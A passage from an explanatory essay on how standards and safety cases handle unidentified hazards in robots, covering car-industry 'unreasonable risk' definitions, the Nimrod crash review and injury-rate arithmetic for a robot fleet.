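| EASA concept papers | Guidance, third issue proposed | Applicant supplies a generalisation bound |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Available since 2024 | Developer sets the targets |
| ISO 13482 | In use | Reliability of safety functions |
| ISO 25785-1 | In preparation for 2028 | Not yet settled |
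| Chinese humanoid standards | In force from April 2027 | Speed and success rates |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | No injury rate |

None of the finished texts requires a company to show that λᵤ is below a particular figure. Even standards that set numerical targets may not specify how confident a company must be of meeting them. Bishop and colleagues note that IEC 61508, for instance, gives failure rates for each safety integrity level but no guidance on how much evidence is needed to be confident of achieving them.

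### Is "absence of unreasonable risk" enough?

The car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances. Waymo and other developers use this definition to decide when to release driverless cars. They argue that no single number can show whether a car meets it, so a company should weigh crash statistics, simulations, hazard analysis and its ability to respond to problems. They could add that if a regulator demanded a figure for unlisted hazards, companies would invent one. Waymo's record on serious injuries suggests that a developer using this approach can achieve good results.

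Critics reply that "unreasonable" leaves too much to the judgement of a company that wants to sell its product. Koopman and Widen's objection to standards built around identified hazards also applies here. A hazard that nobody has identified doesn't appear in the safety case, so the case can look complete because its authors overlooked something.

Safety cases have also failed to deal with hazards they listed. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. A review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of its hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

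Defenders of safety cases can answer that the Nimrod case was badly done, and that recorded defeaters and independent review exist to prevent such mistakes. Britain's nuclear regulator requires a team independent of the supplier to check protection software and its tests. Members of an advisory group that met after Sizewell B also suggested, as a general principle, that confidence in a safety claim should be as high as reasonably practicable. According to Bishop and colleagues, nobody had adopted this principle by 2011.

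A company should account for λᵤ even though, as the developers rightly say, it can't calculate the value before launch. It can state how much it doubts its own argument, how high the injury rate could be if the argument is wrong, and how many people it plans to expose. If the rate could be as high as 50 serious injuries per million hours, 100 robots could cause 10 serious injuries in a year, and the full fleet could cause 1,000. A regulator might reject even the smaller trial, or allow it only with slower arms and lidded cups.
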